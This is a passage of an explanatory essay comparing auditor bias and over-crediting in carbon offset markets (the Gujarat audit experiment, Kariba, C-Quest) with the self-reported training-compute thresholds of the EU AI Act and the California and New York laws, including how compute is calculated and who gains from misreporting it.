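The legal limit for suspended particulate matter (airborne soot and dust) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the existing system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit, whereas auditors had reported 7% above it.

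The auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limit, but the back-checks were widely scattered and included more very clean plants. Bunching alone would not prove cheating, because factories might clean up exactly as much as the law demands, or a compliant regulator might have set the limit where most plants could meet it. In either case, the back-checks would have bunched there too. An auditor who only wanted to please a client would have had no reason to make a clean plant look worse. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample.

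Nobody invents a chimney reading through unconscious bias, so the Gujarat auditors must often have known that their figures were false. The experiment therefore mainly tests the commercial motive for siding with clients. It offers much less evidence about the other explanation, that conscientious auditors persuade themselves a generous assumption is reasonable.

Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the existing system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system. Auditors in the new system still reported some false readings, placing 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, where the back-checks found only 14%.

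The same audit firms reported differently depending on the terms they worked under, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 did so in the second. Within the same season, a firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one.

Factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. (The standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average.) Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. Part of the difference also came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. The estimate drops to 0.14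 or 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, although they give good reasons for thinking those readings were genuine.

Only the dirtiest factories cleaned up, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because an honest audit changed a factory's behaviour when the owner expected the regulator to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than one and a half times over the limit.

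### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues changed four things at once, including who paid the auditor. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If only the fee had gone up, auditors could have kept the extra money. With back-checks but no random assignment, auditors would still have had a reason to be lenient, since lenient auditors were more likely to be rehired. And an auditor assigned at random would still have skipped the samples if the fee didn't cover them.

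There is some evidence about individual parts of the new system. The pollution that auditors reported at plants in the system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began in the second. The timing suggests that the pay made a difference, but the researchers had not randomised when it began, so something else that changed that season could explain the jump.

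Another piece of evidence favours Verra's side of the argument. In the existing system, where plants still chose and paid their auditors, auditors reported more accurately if a client had recently received a surprise back-check. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that checking an auditor's work can help even if the client goes on paying.

Financial markets offer more direct evidence on payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. We would expect this if payment influenced the ratings, although companies were not randomly assigned to agencies.

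Gujarat does not prove Verra wrong about the importance of oversight, but the old system there had oversight, and auditors invented figures despite needing certification and risking its loss. Nobody went back to measure again. Verra's account of its own system covers accreditation, staff reviews and scorecards, but does not mention unannounced repeat visits.

In 2024 Renoster, a firm that rates carbon credits, proposed a system similar to the Gujarat package, with auditors assigned at random from a pool, payment from a global fund and bonuses for finding overclaimed credits. According to Mongabay, Verra replied that random assignment would be "complicated" and that bringing in auditors from outside a region could by itself double the cost of an audit.

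Audit fees in Gujarat nearly doubled under the reform, mostly because auditors now had to do work they were already supposed to be doing. Duflo and colleagues put the total cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300, but warned that these numbers were far from definitive. A doubled audit fee would be a minor expense for a forest project selling millions of dollars' worth of credits, but could be a serious one for a small cookstove scheme.

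The research persuaded the regulator in Gujarat to change its audit rules. 3ie, which supported the research, reports that on 23 January 2015 the state adopted random assignment of auditors and checks on their work. Its summary does not mention the central pool or the bonuses, so the state may have adopted only part of what the researchers tested. It is also unclear whether the new rules lasted. Duflo and colleagues measured the effects over just two years, and warned that the effects might fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

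### Chimneys and baselines

Back-checks work when a second team can repeat the auditor's measurements. Pollution from a chimney varies from day to day, but a second team with the same equipment can show that an auditor's readings are consistently too low. In a carbon project, a second team could count trees or visit households to see whether they own the stoves, but it could not measure the baseline. In the invented forest example earlier, a back-check would have confirmed every measurement on the ground and missed the 30,000 surplus credits.

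Paying auditors for accuracy runs into the same difficulty, because a registry would have nothing to score them against. It could ask for a second opinion, but two auditors applying the same generous methodology may well agree with each other. It could wait for researchers to estimate the true baseline, but their estimates arrive years later and do not always agree. In a passage that Drilled quotes, Coglianese and Giles write that markets in pollution allowances can rely on real-time monitoring of emissions, whereas offsets rest on "unmeasurable assumptions and judgments". In this respect, training compute is closer to smokestack emissions than to offsets.

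A registry could still assign auditors at random and pay them from a central pool, since neither step requires measuring a baseline. Auditors would no longer fear losing a client, and their unconscious bias might weaken if they stopped thinking of the developer as their client. But they would also know that nobody could prove them wrong about the baseline. Some might question it more carefully, while others might accept the developer's baseline because checking it takes longer and the fee is the same.

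## Who exposed the inflated credits, and why did it take so long?

If everyone in the carbon credit market gained from a larger number, objections should have come mainly from outsiders, or from participants with an unusual reason to fear a false number. We can test this prediction against two scandals, one over a forest in Zimbabwe and the other over cookstoves elsewhere in Africa.

### Kariba's forecast

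The Kariba project covers more than 750,000 hectares of forest in Zimbabwe. Carbon Green Investments (CGI), a Guernsey company, developed the project. South Pole, a Zurich firm that became the world's leading seller of carbon credits, did the carbon calculations and found the buyers. They began work in 2010, and the first crediting period started in July 2011.

South Pole expected the project to generate about 52 million credits, according to reporting in the *New Yorker* that Ostfeld cites. It then applied VM0009, a methodology that Verra had approved, and the estimate rose to nearly 200 million. The methodology requires developers to check their baseline forecast against a reference area, a similar stretch of land outside the project, but Verra didn't require that check for ten years. The baseline therefore stayed in place even after South Pole learned of major problems with the project.

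Verra issued the first credits in 2013, according to Argus Media's *South Pole pulls plug on Kariba* (2023). For about eight years, the two companies could sell credits without anyone having to compare the forecast with what had happened.

South Pole earned more than a consultant's fee from the project. Its contract gave it 25% of sales, and it also bought credits from CGI and resold them at much higher margins. Elgin, Marsh and de Haldevang reported in *Faulty Credits Tarnish South Pole’s Billion-Dollar Carbon Offsets*, a Bloomberg investigation from March 2023, that South Pole took about 42% of the project's proceeds. South Pole said it had acted as a buyer of last resort between 2015 and 2019, when the project might otherwise have failed. But it made its largest purchase, of 7.9 million credits, in 2021, after the market had recovered.

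### The people who noticed

Local people complained early, but about who received the money rather than the number of credits. REDD-Monitor's *15.2 million fake carbon credits were sold from the Kariba REDD project* reports that in 2014 a councillor from Binga district told a workshop in Harare that there was an "outcry" because residents had seen no tangible benefit. (REDD+ is the usual name for schemes that pay for protecting forests.) Under the original agreement, 52.5% of sales should have gone to local communities and governments, so they also stood to gain from more credits.

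Sylvera, a London firm that rates carbon credits, found the inflated baseline in 2021, according to its own later account. *Verra's Kariba REDD+ Decision and Market Impact Analysis* (Sylvera, 2025) estimates that future deforestation was overstated by 75–90% and the carbon stored in the forest by about 33%. The firm used satellite radar to detect lost forest and laser measurements to estimate how much carbon the trees held. Only subscribers could read the firm's analysis.

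Other rating firms disagreed about the size of the error. In November 2022 the chief scientist of Renoster estimated that Kariba had claimed 30 times more credits than it deserved, the source of the highest figure in circulation. Sylvera and Calyx Global estimated the overclaiming at five to eight times. BeZero still rated the project BBB in October 2023, meaning each credit had a "moderate" chance of representing a real tonne.

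By 2022 South Pole was also working out how many credits were excess, because the ten-year check was due. It compared satellite images with observations on the ground and estimated 27 million. REDD-Monitor's *The Kariba REDD project reveals a “deep structural flaw”* points out that the public learned this only because somebody leaked the estimate to Follow the Money, a Dutch investigative outlet.

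Follow the Money published its findings in January 2023. South Pole replied on 27 January with *The real facts on Kariba REDD+* (2023), which conceded that deforestation in the reference area would probably be lower than predicted. South Pole had decided to delay selling the credits for 2019–2021, but it insisted that every credit was legitimate. Its *Fact check* (2023) said that Kariba had never over-issued credits and never would.

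The apparent contradiction comes from a correction mechanism in VM0009. If a project receives too many credits in its first decade, it should receive fewer later, so that the total is right after 30 years. A buyer in 2015 might have bought a tonne that the project would not save until 2040, but South Pole still counted the credit as sound.

This defence works only if someone keeps protecting the forest after the money has been made. Sylvera estimated that the companies would have to run Kariba for another 25 years to make up for the credits already generated. Elgin and colleagues put the running cost at $60,000 a month or more, or at least $18 million over that period, with few new credits to pay for it.

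Buyers reacted only after the story became public. Greenchoice, a Dutch energy company that had acquired more than four million Kariba credits, said it was "unpleasantly surprised" and would investigate. Takeda, a drug company, paused future investments with South Pole. Some buyers may have read Sylvera's analysis in 2021 and quietly avoided the project, but that would not have warned anyone else.

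Verra acted nine months after Follow the Money's article. On 16 October 2023 the *New Yorker* published an investigation in which CGI's founder, Steve Wentzel, described some of the company's financial practices as illegal and admitted he had not kept records of how he used Kariba's money. Verra halted the project the next day. It said many of the details were new to it, which may well be true of the finances, but the press had been reporting on Kariba's excess credits since January. South Pole left the project on 27 October.

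### Fifteen million excess credits

CGI withdrew Kariba from Verra's registry in May 2024, during the review (Energy Connects, *Big Carbon-Offsets Project to Be Withdrawn From Key Ledger*). Verra announced the result on 23 September 2025, twelve years after the first credits. Deforestation in the reference area had been much lower than South Pole predicted, and 15.2 million of the 26.8 million credits issued were excess. The table shows what Verra decided to do with all the credits auditors had verified.

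| Kariba credits | Number | Verra's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Excess, already retired | 10,321,531 | Remain valid; CGI asked to buy and cancel replacements |
| Excess, not yet retired | 4,898,989 | Holders invited to cancel them; CGI asked to cover the rest |
| Other issued credits | 11,602,433 | Remain valid |
| Verified but never issued | 10,083,263 | Permanently removed |
| Held in the buffer pool | 5,049,473 | Cancelled |

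Projects contribute credits to the buffer pool, a reserve kept in case a protected forest is later burned or cut down. Verra cancelled Kariba's contribution because it assumed that some of the forest may be lost now that the project has left the registry. Verra did not itself cancel any of the 15.2 million excess credits, and relied on CGI and the credits' holders to act.

REDD-Monitor asks why Verra's figure is so much lower than South Pole's leaked estimate of 27 million. This is probably partly because Verra counted only credits it had issued. If the 10.1 million credits it removed before issuance were also excess, the total is 25.3 million, close to the leaked estimate.

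CGI did not agree to pay. In a letter dated two days after the announcement, it pointed out that Verra had issued the credits after five audits, and asked why Verra had not noticed any anomaly then. It also asked for the data behind the review and a freeze on the compensation process. South Pole did ask Verra to cancel the 2.5 million Kariba credits it still held.

Verra had little leverage over CGI. Normally it could deduct the excess from a project's future credits or sanction the developer's account, but CGI's withdrawal had removed both options. Badgley, Allen and Chay (2025) estimate in *Verra doesn’t have a good solution for excess crediting* that replacing just the retired excess credits would cost about $37 million, even using the lowest-rated forest credits. Verra had less than $24 million in net assets at the start of 2025.

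Badgley and colleagues at the non-profit CarbonPlan argue that these rules encourage developers to collect excess credits early and then leave. They don't show that CGI withdrew for this reason, but a developer in its position could keep its earlier revenue and avoid years of expense by leaving.

Verra's finding also cast doubt on the carbon-neutral claims of companies that had used Kariba credits, including Volkswagen and Nespresso, according to Trellis (2025).

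Verra also asked Kariba's auditors to review their own work on trophy hunting, payments to communities and the project's finances. In its mid-2026 update, Verra reported that the auditors had found no evidence of a breach. It acknowledged that they could consider only the evidence available at the time of their original audits, because CGI's withdrawal prevented them from gathering more. South Pole says in its *Response to Verra’s final update on its Section 6 review into Kariba* (2026) that it applied the carbon accounting method correctly throughout. If so, Kariba received 15 million excess credits even though South Pole followed the accounting rules.

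### C-Quest Capital

The C-Quest case concerns alleged fraud rather than a generous forecast. C-Quest Capital earned credits by distributing cookstoves that were supposed to burn less fuel. In 2024 the US Department of Justice indicted its former chief executive, Ken Newcombe, who had once run the World Bank's carbon finance unit. Prosecutors allege that he falsified emissions data to generate and sell tens of millions of worthless credits, and that investors were defrauded of more than $100 million. In December 2025, Ostfeld still described the fraud as alleged.

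The auditors of C-Quest's projects had reported no irregularities, though nobody has accused them of a crime. C-Quest itself disclosed the alleged fraud, as Verra noted, and by then Newcombe was no longer in charge.

Unlike an outside researcher, new managers could compare the company's internal records with the figures it had submitted, and they had a reason to act, since continuing to use false data could have made them responsible for it. The charges came within about a year of Newcombe leaving Verra's board in 2023.

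Investors were in a more complicated position because they had a reason to want accurate information from a project developer before they invested, even if they would not mind a generous baseline afterwards. An investor who relies on false data can pay far too much for a stake in the developer, and loses again if the credits become impossible to sell. Once invested, though, investors share the profits from over-crediting for as long as nobody finds out, so they have no general interest in a lower number.

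### What the outsiders had to work with

People outside the transaction had little to lose by objecting, but most of them had poor access to data. The table compares how long different groups took to object, counting from Kariba's first credits in 2013. The academic entry refers to work on similar projects in Brazil.

| Who objected | Main source of income | What they could see | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
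| Campaigning writers | Donations and readers | Local complaints, published documents | 5 years |
| Academics | Universities and research grants | Satellite data, published documents | 7 years |
| Rating firms | Subscribers | Radar and laser data, published documents | 8 years, in private |
| Journalists | Readers, public broadcasting and donations | Leaked data, interviews, published documents | Nearly 10 years |

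All of these people had interests of their own. Academics gain from a striking publication and journalists from a scandal, while a rating firm sells more subscriptions if buyers distrust the registry. Campaigners who oppose offsetting altogether may welcome any evidence against it. Their estimates can therefore exaggerate over-crediting. Renoster found that Kariba had received 30 times as many credits as it should have, while Verra's own figures imply about 2.3 times. But none of these groups earned more when Verra issued more credits to Kariba, and every estimate except South Pole's public one indicated over-crediting.

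Part of the delay was unavoidable, because nobody can compare a deforestation forecast with the outcome until some years have passed. The rest had more to do with access to data. South Pole said the project's documentation was online for anyone to scrutinise, but a review of forest projects cited by Ostfeld found that registries do not require developers to release all the data needed to reproduce their calculations, and that key inputs were often missing. An outsider therefore had to rebuild much of the baseline or find someone willing to leak it.

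Even published evidence could go unused. A 2018 audit of the South Cardamom forest project in Cambodia recorded that activities had begun in January 2015, but documented no consultation with local communities until August 2017. The rules required their consent in advance. According to Ostfeld, Verra took no corrective action until Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, shared its preliminary findings in May 2023, about five years after the audit. This failure concerned people's rights rather than the number of credits.

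Some insiders had money at risk, which gave them a reason to investigate but not necessarily to publish. In 2022 South Pole's head of corporate investment looked into CGI's finances and concluded that most of the money from Kariba's credits had "gone astray". The public learned of both this conclusion and South Pole's estimate of excess credits through journalists.

That kind of journalism takes a lot of time and many reporters. Ties Gijzel of Follow the Money had started investigating the trade in credits more than a year before the story appeared in *De aflaathandel van het klimaat*, a programme by the Dutch broadcaster VPRO. He worked with a colleague and with reporters from the *Guardian*, *Die Zeit*, the Swiss broadcaster SRF and the *New Yorker*. Kariba was an obvious target because it was the second most popular project in the voluntary market. By one count there were around 7,000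 projects, and the developers of most of them had little reason to expect a reporter to investigate.

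## What must AI developers report about compute, and who checks it?

European law requires developers of the largest AI models to tell a public authority how much compute they used. State laws in California and New York use training compute only to decide which developers they cover, and do not require anyone to report a figure. Neither the EU nor the two states require an outside auditor to check the calculation, whereas every carbon credit that Verra issues has at least been audited.

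### The European rules

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and may therefore pose a systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. It can try to persuade the European Commission that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities.

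Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it, and must supply evidence. It is unclear when a developer "learns" this. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers notify when they commit chips to the training run, at most two weeks before it starts. By then a developer has tested the design on a smaller scale and can estimate the compute with some confidence, but has not yet spent most of the money.

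Training a leading model usually takes two to four months, so a compute report filed before training ends is a forecast. Unlike with a forest's baseline, the developer can within months compare this forecast with the compute actually used.

Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models, whether above or below the threshold, to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI of the Act, this must include the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Developers have to hand it over only at the request of a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Developers of open-source models below the threshold are exempt if they publish the model's parameters and don't make money from the model.

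A developer that estimates its model's compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has to file a compute report. If it estimates 9 × 10²⁴ for the same model, it files nothing and keeps the calculation in its own records. The Commission has most reason to check figures just below the threshold, but it will not see them unless it asks. A carbon project developer, by contrast, has to submit its number to the registry to get any credits.

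These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's other rules, such as those on AI used in recruitment, but the National Law Review notes that the timetable for general-purpose models did not change.

### The American rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and about very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

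California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. The count includes later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The transparency report must include details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but the statute does not require it to include training compute.

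New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments passed in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The act also requires large developers to register with the state but, like California's law, uses compute only to determine whether it applies.

| Law | Threshold | Must the developer file a compute figure? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
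| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes above the threshold, otherwise only on request | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

In both states, a developer that concludes it used fewer than 10²⁶ operations doesn't have to show anyone the calculation. Officials who suspected the conclusion was wrong could investigate, but they would have no filed figure to start from.

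### What belongs in the total

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) settled much of the uncertainty over what compute to count. Their general rule is that developers should count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The table shows how the Commission applies this rule.

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning that adjust the model's parameters | Yes |
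| Generating private synthetic data (training data made by an AI model) | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training a larger model for the new one to imitate | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score the new model's answers | No |

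The rule on private synthetic data covers data the developer throws away. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten.

Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving synthetic data out of the compute total, although they acknowledged that the AI Act's preamble mentions it. They pointed out that an inspector can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, or which model wrote it. The Commission's total includes synthetic data, which makes it more complete than theirs but harder for outsiders to verify.

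The two also differ on how to count compute for combined models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and uses their parameters to build a larger model. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, or 10²⁵ FLOP, though they conceded that developers could hide compute this way. The Commission's rule appears to require the sum, 10²⁶ FLOP.

Distillation, or training one model to imitate another, gives developers more room to report a low compute total. A developer might spend 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a large model and then train a small one to copy its answers. The small model benefits from the large model's training, but its total doesn't include that compute. The developer only has to add the compute used to generate any private training data for the small model with the large one.

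These rules are not legally binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its own enforcement on the guidelines.

### Two ways to calculate it

The Commission lets developers calculate training compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips they used. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

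training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion (10¹¹) parameters on 15 trillion (1.5 × 10¹³) tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10% below the European threshold.

Calculating from the hardware requires four other numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the result of another calculation. Erben and colleagues report that utilisation is typically between 20% and 60% when developers train language models.

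Suppose the developer used 4,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the same as Nvidia's H100. At full speed, they would have performed 2.07 × 10²⁵ operations. The actual total depends on the utilisation.

| Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 40% | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 50% | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
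| 60% | 1.24 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

For the same chips and the same 60 days, a developer that assumes 50% must notify the Commission but one that assumes 40% does not, because the duty starts at about 48%.

The developer can measure utilisation, and the calculation by size provides a check on it. If the model has 100 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, the chips did 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of useful work, so utilisation was about 43%. Logs showing 50% might still be right, because chips often repeat some calculations to save memory and the logs may include this extra work. The Commission allows developers to leave it out.

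The parameter count can also be wrong. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters should go into the formula. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, the correct answer is still 9 × 10²⁴, while the full parameter count would give 5.4 × 10²⁵.

A chip's peak speed also roughly doubles when it works with less precise 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The Commission counts operations the same way at any precision, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit speed in the formula would report about half the true total.

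The simple formulas work well with good data. Erben and colleagues tested the size formula on Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta published unusually full details. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a much more detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. They also cite research in which the size and hardware methods differed by up to a factor of two when researchers had to guess some inputs.

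The Commission also had to guess at some figures when it estimated the compute of eight small models in an annex to its guidelines. It used the estimates to help set a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for deciding which models count as general-purpose. For two of the models it had only the chip hours, so it assumed 50% utilisation. This put one of them, an image generator, at about 10²³ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the estimate would have been 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, below the threshold.

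### A 30% margin

Developers may use any method to estimate compute, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions. The European Commission explains that compute can be difficult to estimate precisely, for example before training has finished.

In the worked example, a developer that assumed 40% utilisation when the chips achieved 50% would underestimate its compute by about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The error is 25% of its estimate, which is within the margin, but the true total would be above the threshold. The same could happen with any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

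The margin would make it hard to show that such a developer had misreported, even though it does not raise the legal threshold. The margin is easier to justify for a forecast than for a finished training run, because the developer can check its logs after the run.

A 30% error is small compared with the errors in carbon credits. But near the 10²⁵ threshold, a small error can matter as much as a large one, because an AI developer's duties change all at once there, while a carbon developer's gain rises gradually with each extra credit.

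### Who checks the figure?

In the EU, the Commission is responsible for checking what developers report, acting through the AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in annual sales would be €300 million. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that developers can also be fined for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer.

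The Commission unit that will use the new powers had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Besides checking compute, they have to examine safety tests, incidents and cybersecurity.

The number of models above the threshold is growing too. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Erben and colleagues had estimated the number for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with results ranging from 25 models to about 2,000. They recommended using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raising it as training runs grow.

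The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note. But by April it had not committed to an update, Bertuzzi reported. A higher threshold would leave the AI Office with fewer models to supervise, though developers would still calculate for themselves whether their models exceeded it.

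The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as 24 August. Its author, Mätzler, is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU.

One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already in use. The other, sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, concerned how they complied with copyright law. Mondaq's account mentions no question about training compute. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office must therefore already have had a list of these developers, probably based at least partly on their own notifications.

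The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes those questions and an open letter by three civil society groups, which researchers and two members of the European Parliament supported. The groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute.

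### How the Commission could check

The AI Office could start by asking for both calculations and comparing them. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold gap as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. A smaller gap would be harder to interpret, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The AI Office could also calculate a third figure from the developer's reported energy use.

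This would catch careless mistakes, but probably not a determined cheat, because every input comes from the developer. Suppose the model in the worked example had really trained on 20 trillion tokens over 80 days, for a true total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer reported 15 trillion tokens and 60 days instead, both methods would give 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer could also reduce the reported energy figure by a quarter to match. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing estimates cannot detect this kind of fraud without access to the hardware or a trusted third party.

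A more independent approach would be to test the model and infer how much compute it needed. Models trained with more compute tend to predict unseen text better, and the improvement is fairly regular, so a model that performs far better than expected from its reported compute deserves a closer look. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, so an unexpectedly good model may be the result of efficient training, and its developer will naturally give that explanation.

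The Commission could partly check reported compute by using its power to evaluate models. An inspector with access to a model's parameters could count them, but the finished model contains no record of how many tokens it was trained on. To check the token count, the inspector would need the training logs or records kept by someone else, such as a cloud provider.

### What the public can see

Developers notify the AI Office through EU SEND, a confidential filing system described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Secrecy is reasonable because details of a training run can reveal a lot to competitors. But it also means that outsiders who suspect a compute report is wrong cannot look it up. Carbon markets had a safeguard here, since academics and campaigners could study Verra's project documents, incomplete as they were, and argue about them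 in public.

Few developers voluntarily publish how much compute they use for training. The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard led by Stanford University researchers, listed training compute among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. The average overall transparency score was about 40 out of 100.

Erben and colleagues likewise call compute reporting "an unusual practice among developers", and say that those who do it seldom explain how they calculated their figures. They found that among the makers of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

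When a developer releases a model's parameters, anyone can count them to get one of the two numbers in the size formula. The public still has to take the developer's word for the other, the number of tokens.

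## Who gains from a wrong compute figure?

Outsiders usually have to take a developer's word for its training compute, so it matters what the developer gains from a particular number. In the carbon market, every extra credit was worth a few dollars, and everyone involved in a sale wanted more of them. With compute, some AI developers gain from a low figure and some would rather advertise a high one, but many gain nothing by misleading the regulator in either direction.

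### A line instead of a price

The carbon developer in the earlier example earned $4.80 after the levy on each of the 300,000 credits. An AI developer that understates its compute gains nothing until the reported figure drops below a threshold, when it gets the full benefit at once. The table shows three invented cases under the EU's rules.

| True compute (FLOP) | Reported compute (FLOP) | What the developer gains |
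|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | Nothing, because the same duties apply |
| 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | It avoids all the extra duties |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | Nothing, because it had no extra duties |

The first developer hides more than 300 times as many operations as the second and gets nothing for it.

Erben and colleagues name two main concerns in a study that was written for the EU's Joint Research Centre but doesn't represent its views. Developers may under-report their compute to avoid the extra duties, or they may fail to declare a large training run at all. Near the threshold these look the same to the Commission, because a developer whose figure is below 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't have to file anything. But an under-reporter should have technical documentation with a false total, which the AI Office can later request and test. If a developer has hidden the whole run, the AI Office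 may not know there is anything to request.

### Developers near the line and far above it

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, has listed 33 models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Six of them have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP: two from the start-up Inflection and one each from Aramco, Mistral, Huawei and Zhipu. A slightly lower figure would make a legal difference for models like these or their successors.

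The largest developers have much less to gain from underreporting. Epoch AI's highest estimate is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok-3, so xAI would have to report about a 46th of that to fall below the European threshold. Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its test scores to within a factor of 2.2 on average, so a 46-fold gap would be easy to notice. A company that has already declared one model also has risk procedures in place, so it saves less by hiding the next one.

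Some developers have reason to publicize a high figure, because scale impresses investors, customers and potential recruits. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Inflection published the figure of 10²⁵ FLOP when it launched Inflection-2. But Inflection promoted the next version, Inflection-2.5, for its efficiency, and claimed to have used 40% of the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that comes to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the European threshold. Epoch AI still listed Inflection-2.5 at 10²⁵ FLOP because it outperformed Inflection-2.

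Neither claim is known to be false, and Inflection made both before the EU's reporting duties applied. They show that a high figure helps a company advertise its size, while a low one helps it advertise its efficiency. A developer that gave investors a high figure and the Commission a low one would also create evidence against itself.

Developers could have a reason to exaggerate their compute to the regulator too if the threshold rose with the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues discuss setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. If the leading developer then claimed 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁶, the threshold would double from 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and some smaller models, possibly including the developer's own, would fall below it. Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories might disclose information strategically to raise the threshold.

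### A low figure without a lie

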